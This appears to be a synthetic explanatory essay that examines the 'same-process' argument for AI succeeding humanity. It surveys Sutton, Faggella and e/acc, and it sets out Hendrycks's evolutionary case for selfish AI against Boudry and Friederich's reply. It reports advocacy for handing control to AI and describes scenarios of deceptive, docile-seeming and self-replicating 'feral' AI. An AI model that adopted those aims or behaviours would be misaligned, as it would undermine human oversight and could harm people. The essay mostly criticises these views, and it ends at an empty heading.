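# Whether what replaces humanity is good if the process that made humanity was good

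## Successors, replacement and what it means to call an origin good

Successionism is the view that it would be good for a suitable successor to replace humans, or at least that humans should not resist the change. A successor is any kind of being that takes over the place humans now hold, whether or not it descends from them. Most successionists today expect the successor to be artificial intelligence (AI). One of their arguments, the same-process argument, is based on how humans came about. Evolution produced humans at the expense of much that lived before them, and most people think it good that humans arrived. Successionists who make this argument conclude that whatever the same process brings next will be good too.

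The definition includes the words "should not resist" because many successionists rely on them. Jan Kulveit's October 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* describes ideologies that present the replacement of humanity by AI as some combination of desirable, heroic and inevitable. Someone who says only that replacement is inevitable has not claimed that it would be good. The same-process argument is meant to supply a reason to welcome it.

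The process that made humanity is evolution by natural selection. Organisms of one kind differ from each other, their offspring tend to resemble them, and some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave. When these conditions hold, the variants that leave more offspring become more common over the generations. This involves no foresight or goal. Biologists define fitness as an organism's expected success in leaving copies or offspring in a given environment. They use expected success because luck also affects the outcome, so a hare killed by lightning at a month old may have been perfectly fit. Fitness also depends on the environment, since a white coat hides a hare on snow but makes it easy to see on bare ground. The hare's enjoyment of its life counts toward its fitness only so far as it affects breeding.

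### Four things called succession

Writers use "succession" for at least four different events, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for another.

Each generation in a lineage closely resembles its parents, but after enough generations the descendants can be a different kind of animal, even though no single birth marks the change. Some people hope for a deliberate and much faster version of this, in which humans would alter their own biology or move their minds into computers, and the successors would be altered humans or their children. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, an essay hostile to the idea, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in *The Precipice* that preserving humanity forever as it now is might "squander our legacy".

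One species can also displace another. Grey squirrels from North America have replaced the native red squirrel in most of England, without red squirrels evolving into grey ones. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, compares newly built AI systems to an invasive species released on an island. Torres, who criticizes both projects, wants to reserve "AI successionism" for displacement, and complains that the label obscures how many people in Silicon Valley reject displacement but hope for humans to turn into something else. Torres thinks the two camps disagree only about which kind of extinction is best.

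That charge depends on what "human" means. Many of the writers Torres attacks count posthuman descendants as part of humanity if they have certain capacities, such as consciousness. In that usage, as Truthdig points out, the last *Homo sapiens* could die without humanity going extinct. It is clearer to use "human" to mean a member of *Homo sapiens* and to ask separately how much it matters that a successor descends from one. A person might reasonably mind the arrival of strangers more than the slow alteration of their own great-grandchildren, but that is a view about the value of descent, which a definition should not settle in advance.

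The third event is a loss of control, in which humans live on but something else makes the decisions that shape the future. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected the permanent disempowerment of humanity under a benevolent AI. The employee did not prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills 2026) reports a public quarrel over the same prospect. According to Mills's sources, some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity should in many cases hand authority to systems far more intelligent than people. Proponents make a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that people ought to drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Executives at Meta and OpenAI objected,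 and Meta's Alexandr Wang rejected any "handover" of society to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that chief executive Dario Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its AI not to undermine human oversight.

The argument from self-driving cars is that people should give up the wheel because they will be safer as passengers. It depends on there still being people in the car, so it cannot support the fourth event, replacement, which is succession after which no humans remain.

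A successor might arrive through gradual change or displacement, and either route could lead to humans losing control or being replaced. If some people altered themselves and others declined, for example, a new kind of being could descend from humans while humans went on living beside it. Torres calls the hope for such an arrangement the "coexistence view", in contrast to the "replacement view", and thinks the hope is empty. Torres argues that ordinary humans would use up resources and be useless to their superiors, who would have no reason to keep them. This forecast assumes that posthumans would keep only what was useful to them, though people keep many things that are of no use. Still, the forecast gives anyone who says they want successors but not replacement a reason to explain what would prevent replacement once the successors had power.

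Another distinction, which entered the debate in 2026, is between "control" and "experiential" successionism. Control successionism is the view that human decisions and judgements should not steer the future. The mild form is that AI might allow fairer or less corruptible institutions than those made up of people. The strong form is that humans should not choose the direction of the world, or even of their own lives. Experiential successionism is the view that a universe with no humans or other organic life, only AI systems with experiences of their own, would have moral worth and could be better than the present world or a more human future.

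Wanting machines to govern is independent of wanting them to replace humanity. A person could want machines to govern and humans to flourish under them. A person could also grant that a universe of happy machines would have some worth and still oppose replacement, because its worth would not show that anyone may end the present one. Successionism about replacement requires the experiential view's stronger claim, that such a universe would be better, and on most accounts it requires more than that. Granting that an AI could matter morally does not make someone a successionist.

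### Three ways of being good

"It is good that humans exist" sounds like one claim, and almost everyone accepts it. It can mean at least three things.

A thing can be good for someone, as aspirin is good for a person with a headache. It can be good in itself, meaning worth having apart from anything it leads to, as people often say of friendship or happiness. It can also be good as a means, like a dentist's drill, which people want only because it leads to healthy teeth.

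The first sense raises the question of whom human existence is good for. Philosophers disagree about whether it can be good for humans themselves, because if humans had never existed, nobody would have missed out. Among other animals, it has been good for many dogs and very bad for the moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, which the first settlers hunted to extinction within a few centuries of landing.

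In the second sense, the claim means that the world is better for containing human lives, or some of what is in them, such as love or understanding, regardless of who benefits. In the third, humans are good because of what they bring about. Several successionists talk this way. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, quoted in Truthdig, finds grandeur in being a tiny part of a scheme that leads the universe from lower to higher complexity. Google co-founder Larry Page has called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. If humans matter mainly as the step before digital life, they will have served their main purpose once it arrives.

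People who deny that human existence is good divide along similar lines. Philosophical pessimists are judging human life itself when they say it contains so much suffering that it would be better if there were no human life. Radical environmentalists who want humans gone for the sake of the biosphere are judging the effects humans have on everything else, and could still think that human lives are delightful for the people living them.

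What follows about a successor depends on the sense in which the origin of humans was good. Someone who values humans only as a means can lose them without regret once the end is secure, but someone who values human lives for their own sake has to ask whether the successor's lives have the same worth and whether that would make up for the loss of human ones. If the arrival of humans was good because it was good for humans, their replacement would not be good in the same way, since there would be no humans for it to be good for. An argument that switched from one of these senses to another would not establish its conclusion, even if each step sounded right.

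### The draw and the prize

Calling a thing good is also ambiguous because it can refer to how the thing came about or to the thing itself. Suppose that a village holds a fair raffle, in which every ticket has the same chance and a blindfolded child draws the winner in public, but first prize is a hamper of spoiled food. The next year the organiser rigs the draw so that his niece wins an excellent bicycle.

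By a process standard, based on how the results came about, the first year was good and the second was bad. By a product standard, based on what the winner took home, the verdicts are reversed. Both standards are sensible, but they apply to different questions, so describing how the draw was run is no defence of what was in the hamper.

Writers on succession use both standards. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies a product standard to possible AI successors. It asks whether they would be conscious, whether they would be many distinct individuals or something closer to a hive mind, and whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. A successor might develop some of these traits whatever its goal. Even a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, would study physics to build better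 paperclip machines. It might not develop music so easily. A reader could apply all these tests without knowing where the successor came from.

Page's phrase mixes the standards. "Natural" and "next step" describe how digital life would come about, while "desirable" is a verdict on it. Page also expected that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. That expectation might rest on a belief about what digital minds would be like, which would need its own support. If it rests only on their place in the sequence, it is a judgement by process. So is the same-process argument, in which the successor's origin is the reason to welcome it, before anyone has examined the successor itself.

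### A short history of the idea

The English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines might succeed humans less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. His letter "Darwin Among the Machines", signed "Cellarius", appeared in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. Butler argued that a mechanical kingdom had recently arisen, just as plants had developed from minerals and animals had followed plants. He noted that among machines, usefulness to people took the place of natural selection. He predicted that humans would eventually become to machines what horses and dogs were to humans, living in comfortable domestication and probably better off for it.

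Butler's machines would also be morally better than their makers. In his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, published in The Press, they have no jealousy, avarice or guilty conscience, and they surpass humans in self-control. They easily meet a product standard. Yet Butler ended by urging everyone who wished the human species well to wage war to the death against every machine. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, and the letter is broadly comic in places (he imagines steam engines courting). But it already contains the idea that humans might have reason to resist a successor even if it were better than they are, which later writers often overlook.

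Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new machines. He allowed in his letter that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from that possibility. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) foresaw a split between organic and inorganic life, which Leithauser, in a review of the book titled *No Loyalty to DNA*, called more basic than the division between plants and animals. In a 1989 article that Truthdig quotes, Moravec expected machines soon to manage their own design and construction, independently of the human society that created them, and described himself as an author who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last ...". He expected "the children of our minds" to replace humans, rather than keep them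 as pets as Butler had imagined.

For years these ideas belonged mostly to roboticists and futurists. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, gave them a following among investors and programmers. The movement had a manifesto by December 2022, when someone asked Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who led it under the name Beff Jezos, whether the "light of consciousness" it aimed to preserve had to be human. He said it did not. Not everyone in e/acc would have agreed. Truthdig also quotes an issue of the movement's newsletter that lists human flourishing among its core values, and the investor Garry Tan's denial that e/acc meant replacing humans with robots. Truthdig suspects that such statements are marketing, but they may equally show that people had joined for different reasons.

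Richard Sutton, a researcher at the University of Alberta, gave the view academic weight. He received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in March 2025. Sutton has argued that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should not resist it, and he compares AI systems to children. In *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Slashdot's summary of an October 2025 Wall Street Journal article, the journalist recalls first encountering such views "a couple of years ago" in a post by Sutton, which dates Sutton's public advocacy to about 2023. Sutton also told the journalist that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA.

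In 2025 Daniel Faggella, a writer who thinks humans cannot expect to stay in charge, began holding invitation-only meetings under the title "Worthy Successor". "Worthy" is a condition that a successor could fail to meet. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) opens at one of these meetings, where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who had come to disagree, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing.

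## The argument from the same process, premise by premise

People who make the same-process argument seldom write it out in full. It tends to come up as a remark that older forms of life gave way to humans, so humans should expect to give way in turn. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. It is good that humans came to exist.
2. A certain process produced them.
3. If a process made one outcome good, its later outcomes are good as well.
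4. The successor comes from that same process.
5. So the successor is good.

Premise 3 is the inheritance premise. Without it, the argument has one good outcome and no reason to expect another.

There is a small gap between premises 2 and 3. Premise 2 claims only that a process produced humans, whereas the inheritance premise is about a process that *makes* an outcome good. The press that printed *Middlemarch* produced a good book, but George Eliot made it good, so the book's quality is no reason to expect the next book from that press to be good. Someone defending the argument therefore has to claim that evolution is responsible for what is good about humans as well as for their existence.

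With that repair, the argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Let *M(h)* mean that the process made the arrival of humans good, *P(x)* that the process produced *x*, and *G(x)* that it is good that *x* came to exist. Let *s* be the successor, and let *x* range over later outcomes of the process. Then:

$$M(h),\quad M(h)\rightarrow \forall x\,(P(x)\rightarrow G(x)),\quad P(s)\ \ \vdash\ \ G(s)$$

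The inference works only if "good" and "the process" mean the same thing on every line, and in ordinary speech both tend to shift.

Many people accept premise 1 because they are thinking of themselves and the people they love, for whom it is good to be alive. A successor that replaced humans could hardly be good for those people. The conclusion may well be true if it means that the successor's arrival is good for the successor, as the arrival of rats in New Zealand was good for the rats, but then it gives humans no reason to welcome the successor.

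The meaning of "the process" also shifts between premises. Premise 2 is plausible if the process is natural selection, but premise 4 is plausible only if the process is broad enough to include engineers building a machine. A defender may then start calling it "progress" or "the development of the universe". The argument is invalid if it uses the narrow meaning in premise 2 and the broad one in premise 4. Using the broad meaning in both keeps the argument valid but makes premise 3, the inheritance premise, harder to believe, because it then has to cover everything else the universe has developed, including bubonic plague.

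Even the valid form is not an argument for replacement, because premise 1 and the conclusion are both about something coming into existence, not about whether what already exists should go. Parents can welcome a second child as much as the first without thinking that the first should leave.

### Three versions

The five steps can express quite different thoughts, depending on why someone believes the inheritance premise.

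In the process version, anything the process makes is good because the process made it. The inheritance premise is then true almost by definition, but premise 1 no longer supports anything. If humans are good because the process made them, a person has to believe in the worth of the process before they can conclude anything from the human case. Effective accelerationists, who find that worth in a thermodynamic tendency of the universe, come closest to this version. It also implies that everything else the process has made is good, so the guinea worm, which can grow to a metre long under human skin before coming out through a blister, would be good too.

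The consistency version is about whether humans are entitled to refuse a successor. Most people are glad that the apes of six million years ago couldn't keep the world for apes like themselves, so it seems unfair for humans to claim a veto that they are glad nobody had before them. This version doesn't need the inheritance premise, because it relies on a comparison between the apes' position and the human one. Its conclusion is also weaker. If the argument succeeds, humans have no right to object to a successor, but the successor might still be awful.

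The feature version depends on two claims, that the arrival of humans was good because of something they have, such as intelligence or the capacity for love, and that their successor will have more of it. The process hardly matters, because a mind with the same feature would be just as good if lightning had assembled it by accident in a swamp. Evolution serves only as evidence that the successor will have more of the feature, since a process that has increased it before might do so again. The philosopher Derek Shiller makes an argument of this kind based on the quality of lives.

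A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why the feature version is hard to avoid. The reader points out that anyone who says what determines value has allowed that replacing humans could turn out to be best. Someone who thinks humans matter because they are intelligent has to admit that a more intelligent being might matter more. A defender of humanity can reply that several things matter and a successor might have more of one and less of another, or that particular people matter in a way that can't be quantified. But the commenter is right that a list of admirable human qualities isn't enough to rule out replacing humans, because something else could have those qualities too.

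### Sutton's ages of the universe

Richard Sutton gives the most developed account of AI as the next stage in a single history, though he does not set out the five steps himself. He explained it in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that turns to succession in its last part.

Sutton divides the history of the universe into four stages. Dust gathers into stars, stars make planets, and planets can give rise to life. He calls plants and animals, including humans, replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence arises. In the fourth stage, which he thinks is now beginning, the interesting new things are designed. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it in ways, and at speeds, that replication does not allow. People have long designed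 buildings and tools, but AI could itself be capable of design. AIs would then design other AIs, and replication might eventually stop. Sutton put this stage in the title of his first large public talk after the Turing Award, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

An undated set of slides by Sutton gives a timeline that starts with the Big Bang 14 billion years ago. It continues through the first replicators 3.7 billion years ago and humans one million years ago to writing, industry and computers. Artificial intelligence and superintelligence, meaning intelligence well beyond the human level, come last, with a question mark in place of a date. The timeline includes only steps on the way from the Big Bang to computers and AI. It omits insects and grasses, though they cover far more of the planet than computers do. Selecting steps in this way would make any result look like the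 one that history was progressing towards.

According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, Sutton thinks part of humanity's role in the universe is to build machines clever enough to become designers themselves. It is not clear where such a role could come from. A doorman has a role because somebody hired him, and a heart has one because hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive and pass hearts on to their offspring. Nobody hired humanity to build designers, and universes were not selected for producing them. Without something of that kind, "role" can mean only that humans are able to build the machines, and humans are also able to build many things they should not.

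Sutton's ages of the universe also raise a problem for premise 4. He says that humans came from replication and that their successor will come from design, and he thinks this difference is large enough to separate one age from the next. If the process in premise 2 is replication, his history makes premise 4 false. He can say that one process produces both only if that process is the whole development of the universe, but then the inheritance premise must also apply to stars and planets. It is hard to say what would make a star good, apart from its usefulness to nearby life.

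### From inevitable to good

Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable does not depend on the ages. He gave it to Patel in four parts:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
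4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that the world will pass to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented. Patel accepted all four parts.

The argument's four parts support a loss of control much better than they support replacement. The last part is about who gets resources and power, and people can lose both without dying out. Elsewhere, in a passage that Truthdig quotes, Sutton goes further and writes that the machines may "displace us from existence". That claim needs a fifth part explaining why the less powerful party disappears. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, describes a 2023 panel at which Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, rejected this idea, saying there were "virtually zero instances" in the historical record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But humans exterminated the moa, and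 hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow within three decades of European naturalists first describing it. These two cases weaken his reassurance, although they don't show that extinction is the rule.

"Inevitable" also seems too strong for what the four parts establish. Governments with no shared view of how the world should be run still agreed to stop making the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. According to Rifat, the 2023 panel broadly agreed that technology often appears to follow a fixed path of progress, but that history is full of unforeseen downturns and individual decisions can have consequences. Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary. If people are free to decline, calling the change inevitable requires a reason to think they will all accept. Perhaps everyone would accept one small augmentation after another until nobody was left unaugmented, but that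 is a prediction about what people will want, and it could be wrong.

Even if succession is inevitable, it could still be bad. In the abstract of *The future of AI* (2026), a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, and infers that people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But the sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, which is much more certain than superintelligence, and that certainty is no reason to embrace it or be proud of it.

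Sutton's confidence that the outcome will be good has varied. In the Patel interview he said it could be good, less good or bad. On a visit to the National University of Singapore he was more confident and expected an "unalloyed good" for the world, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. The four parts of his argument cannot justify that confidence, since they are consistent with every outcome he allowed for in the interview.

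One way to fill the gap is to read "embrace it" as practical advice. When people cannot prevent something but can affect how it goes, they may do better by helping than by fighting. For example, parents who accept that a teenager will leave home can teach him to cook. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that succession might go badly, because otherwise there would be nothing to help with. It supports an attitude to the successor without showing that the successor would be good.

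Sutton expects AI to succeed humanity because it will be more intelligent and will therefore gain power. A better premise is that more intelligent beings also use power better. If so, the cause of the succession is also what makes it good. Sutton seems to have something like this in mind when he asks, in a remark reported by Slashdot, why an AI that became smarter than people should not also be more powerful. There is some evidence for the premise. People stopped burning witches partly because they came to understand more about illness and bad harvests, and it is reasonable to hope that understanding will keep improving conduct.

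With this premise, Sutton's case becomes a feature version in which the feature is intelligence. He told Patel that he likes the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, a founder of AI, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By that definition, a more intelligent being is better at getting what it wants, whatever that is. It follows that its rule would be good only if goals also improve as intelligence grows. Sutton does not argue that they do, and he seems to doubt that there is an agreed standard by which goals could improve. When Patel suggested giving AI "prosocial" values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on.

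Sutton also appeals to kinship. If AIs are humanity's offspring, people might be proud of them without first checking their goals. But Sutton says people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring or to be horrified at them as strangers, and he finds it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice. If people can choose how to regard AIs, their choice isn't evidence that the successor will be good. Patel replied that Nazis were human, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis whatever their ancestry.

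### Faggella's ladder

Daniel Faggella, who runs the "Worthy Successor" meetings, chooses a broader feature than intelligence, and his is the clearest feature version. He explained it in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*, a podcast episode that the institute released in May 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.)

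Faggella takes two terms from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza. *Conatus* is a thing's drive to go on existing, and *potentia* is all the power it can use to do so. Hard shells, flight, speech and the use of tools all count as potentia. The earliest living things had no senses and bumped into whatever was there. Sight emerged, then new ways of moving, and at some point consciousness. As potentia grew, living things could have goals that had been impossible for their ancestors. Unlike a sea snail, a person can care about romantic love, painting or the good of a community.

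Faggella argues that everything people now think worthy became possible because potentia expanded, and he sees no reason to believe that the expansion is over. A creature that could only tell light from dark might wrongly have thought that life had nothing more to discover. Faggella suspects that nobody could seriously claim that humans have already attained all the highest goods. He concludes that potentia ought to keep growing past the human stage so that new goods can appear.

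Faggella adds an argument from survival, which he calls keeping the torch of life alight. An asteroid, a supervolcano or a hostile alien species could end life on Earth, and a more powerful successor could deal with more of these threats than humans can. This makes the successor good as a means, and the argument does not depend on the ladder. But it would also favour any successor that was hard to kill, including one with no inner life, so Faggella needs the ladder to explain why being hard to kill would not be enough.

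Faggella would reject such a successor. He told the Future of Life Institute that an AI that consumed whole stars while pursuing some narrow goal and feeling nothing would be unworthy. He would more readily hand over "the keys" to one that could explain ideas no human could have discovered, and let him sample experiences as far from his own as his are from a gerbil's. These tests judge the successor rather than the process that made it, so the ladder does not need premise 4. He is also in less of a hurry than many successionists. He does not want to wreck what exists now for something hypothetical, and when people say they would rather value what they have, he admits he has no counter-argument.

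The weak point is the step from past goods to future ones. Faggella shows that human goods required a certain amount of potentia, but it does not follow that more potentia will bring more good. A cellist needs hands, for example, but a third hand would not improve her playing. Growing powers have also made new evils possible. Humans can despair and run prison camps, which sea snails cannot do. Faggella himself remarks that people live like gods compared with earlier generations, and yet depression, anxiety and war are common. For more potentia to make things better overall, the goods have to grow faster than the evils, and he gives no reason to expect that they will.

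The ladder also doesn't show that humans have to disappear, or that their decline would be good. Sea snails still exist alongside beings who can fall in love, so a successor with higher goods could in principle exist alongside humans. Faggella does not expect humans to have a great place in the world afterwards, but that expectation comes from his view of how powerful things behave rather than from the ladder.

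*Excerpt from Ishmael by Daniel Quinn…*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case with a parable from Quinn's novel. A jellyfish tells the history of life, from the first microorganisms onwards, and proudly presents the appearance of jellyfish as its climax. The post then raises the possibility that humans are in the jellyfish's position, with higher forms of sentience still to come. They might be, but the jellyfish's mistake was to suppose that history had been heading towards one particular creature, and someone who treats AI as the climax can make the same mistake.

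### If it was not good that humans came to exist

Some people reject premise 1. Antinatalists hold that it is wrong, or at least regrettable, to bring new people into existence, and Aeon's *The future of humanism from Toni Morrison to Nick Bostrom* counts antinatalism among the ideologies that have moved from the fringes into the mainstream. The philosopher David Benatar gives the best-known argument for antinatalism, which relies on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. He argues that if a person never exists, the absence of their pain is good, even though nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody is there to miss it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no drawback. If that holds for every human life, it was not good that any of them began. Many philosophers reject the asymmetry. If an absent pain can be good when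 nobody benefits, it is hard to see why an absent pleasure cannot be bad when nobody loses out.

Animal suffering is another reason to doubt premise 1. People slaughter tens of billions of farmed land animals every year, many of them after short lives in cages or crowded sheds. Someone who gives a hen's suffering even a small fraction of the weight of a person's might conclude that the arrival of humans has done more harm than good. But concern for animals can also support premise 1. A cod may lay millions of eggs, of which about two survive to breed if the population is steady. If even a few of the others can suffer before they starve or are eaten, there was enormous suffering in nature long before there were farms. Humans are the only animals known to have thought about reducing it. A person who reasons this way could be glad that humans arrived but still think evolution a dreadful process,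 and so reject the process version.

Anyone who denies premise 1 will reject the same-process argument, but that alone does not make the successor bad. If they keep the inheritance premise, they have reason to fear the successor, because any reason to think that a process passes on goodness would presumably apply to badness too. If they drop it, they have to judge the successor by what it would be like. Benatar's asymmetry covers anything that can feel pain, so an antinatalist who accepted it could be content for humans to die out and still oppose building conscious machines to follow them. The asymmetry gives no reason to oppose an unconscious machine on those grounds, or to want one. Someone who regrets humanity because of animal farming would ask how the successor would treat weaker minds. A machine that runs on electricity would not need to eat animals, but it might use them in other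 ways.

Sutton himself comes close to making this point. He told Patel that humanity has not had a very good track record, though it may be the best thing there has been, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". A poor record is a reason to want something different, but also a reason not to trust whatever produced humanity to do better next time. Patel replied that someone in Russia in the early 1900s could have thought the tsar was making a mess of things and still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it.

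## Whether humans and their successors come from the same process

Premise 4 of the same-process argument is that the successor comes from the process that produced humans. If that process is evolution by natural selection, biologists have a standard test for what belongs to it. Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: variation, differential reproduction and inheritance. The inheritance condition requires that parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more. Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) shows that this is slightly too strict. Suppose that height runs in families, and that tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones for one generation only. The next generation will be taller, even though tall individuals no longer have a reproductive advantage.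 Later versions therefore require only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait itself.

The conditions do not require genes or a struggle over scarce resources, though people associate both with Darwin. Lewontin explicitly allows for cultural inheritance, and a strain of bacteria that divides faster than another will become more common even when both have plenty of food.

They do not even require life. Lewontin describes experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules in a test tube and occasional mistakes produced mutants. When the mixture contained a chemical that slowed the copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes, but a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. If the two started in equal numbers and kept to those rates, the ratio of mutants to originals after *t* minutes would be:

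$$\frac{N_{\text{mutant}}(t)}{N_{\text{original}}(t)} = 2^{\,t/2.0\;-\;t/4.1}$$

After 41 minutes, mutants would outnumber originals by more than 1,400 to one. Without the chemical, both kinds doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

### Species, cultures and products

Biological species, including humans, meet Lewontin's conditions easily. In populations that kept cattle, for example, some adults could digest milk and others could not. The ability ran in families, and people who had it seem to have left more children, so most adults in northern Europe now have it. But it was useful only because people had learned to herd cattle and taught their children to do the same, so culture had already changed what natural selection favoured in humans.

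Culture can itself meet the conditions in two ways. A custom can affect how many children people have, as when a religion encourages large families and the children keep their parents' faith. A custom can also spread by imitation, regardless of its effect on the birth rate. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect in nineteenth-century America, grew for decades by converting adults and taking in orphans.

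Inheritance is less orderly in culture than in most of biology. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that ideas pass between contemporaries, and from older people to younger ones who are not their children, so the lines of descent become tangled. People also plan more of their culture than they used to, for example by codifying laws and standardising languages that earlier generations mostly let drift.

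AI systems that firms build and sell meet the conditions too. Models from different companies vary, new versions build on old ones, and companies develop the successful ones further and drop the rest. The population consists of designs rather than copies, because copies of one model have no differences for selection to act on. Language models also inherit from people by learning from text that people wrote, which is probably the best evidence for premise 4. If culture is part of what produced modern humans, and AI takes in that culture as a pupil does, the two origins have more in common than a comparison of brains with computer chips would suggest.

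Humans, customs and AI systems therefore all evolve by natural selection in Lewontin's sense. Kettle designs do too, because manufacturers vary them and copy the ones that sell, so sharing this process supports premise 4 less than it seems to.

### Selfish machines and friendly dogs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which would tend to make them selfish. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures because those that look after themselves usually leave more descendants. Altruism evolves in special circumstances, such as when the helper and the helped are relatives or can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances would hold between humans and an AI that surpassed them at everything, since the AI would not be related to them and would gain little from their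 favours.

Companies and governments compete with each other and will adopt whichever AI agents work best. A sales agent that misleads customers may close more deals than an honest one, and if it does, firms will use it more. This can happen even if nobody wants a deceitful machine and the machine has no selfish intentions. Hendrycks also expects the change to be quick, because AI systems can go through many generations in the time it takes to raise one child.

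Hendrycks thus accepts something close to premise 4, and he expects the successor to be bad because of it. Anyone who uses Lewontin's conditions to support premise 4 needs to answer his argument.

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems meet the conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They rely on a later book by Godfrey-Smith, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, copying is accurate but not perfect, offspring inherit only from their parents, small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Other cases are marginal, such as an empire that grows as its neighbours shrink but has nothing that counts as offspring.

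AI development is some way from the clearest cases. Firms borrow from each other's systems, and engineers can redesign a large part of a system at once instead of waiting for small changes to accumulate. People with some foresight also decide which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich think this difference matters most, and they compare it to dog breeding. Dogs vary, their puppies resemble them, and some have more puppies than others, so they meet all three conditions. But for centuries people have killed dogs that attacked humans or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient. Other breeds are fierce because their breeders wanted fierce dogs.

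Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection, with some support from Godfrey-Smith, who writes that it has no theoretical importance within biology and that preference and choice play a large part in many cases of natural selection. Peahens, for instance, choose mates with impressive trains. Boudry and Friederich reply that a distinction can be irrelevant to whether a population evolves and still make a great difference to what it evolves into. They are right, but choice alone does not make selection like breeding, since a peahen, unlike a breeder, chooses a mate without planning for future generations.

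This reply assumes that AI developers are free to choose as breeders do. Hendrycks thinks competition will take away that freedom, since a firm that insists on a gentler but less effective agent will lose business to one that does not. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition favours whatever customers and regulators reward, which may be safety. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Hendrycks grants that competition can make a technology safer.

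The comparison with airlines works better for faults that customers can detect. Everyone finds out when a plane crashes, but a customer may never find out that an AI has misled him, and then the market rewards a good impression rather than honesty. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aviation, because it has so many uses and engineers understand its inner workings less well.

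Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that understands how people are selecting it and pretends to be docile. Such an AI must already have had selfish aims to hide, so the pretence does not explain where its selfishness came from. Natural selection could explain it only if each generation of AI were slightly more selfish than the one before, without its designers noticing and selecting against the change. They know of no compelling reason to expect this, but do not rule out a catastrophe in which a deceptive AI becomes selfish in some other way.

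Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could evolve the traits he fears if they began to copy themselves without supervision, with variations, and to compete for computing power and money. They call this "going feral", the term for domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. They also warn that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could select its systems for killing.

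In *The Selfish Machine*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Boudry (2025) reports that his and Friederich's views moved closer together. Boudry had been the less worried of the two, and he now takes evolutionary dangers more seriously. Friederich now worries less that evolution will make AI selfish, but he still fears other kinds of disaster.

The dispute makes it harder to use premise 4 to reassure people. Feral AI would come from the process most like the one that produced humans, and both sides think it would be dangerous. AI that people had bred carefully would be more likely to be gentle, but its origin would be less like that of humans.

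Boudry and Friederich expect natural selection to matter even less as AI becomes more intelligent. They argue that a mind far superior to human minds would have no reason to leave its development to a blind process when it could plan it. This is plausible for a single AI. If there were many, each could plan its own improvements and still compete with the others, and those whose plans made them spread fastest would become the most common. Similarly, nobody planned the growth of the human population, even though people have planned harvests and voyages for thousands of years.

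### Which process is "the" process?

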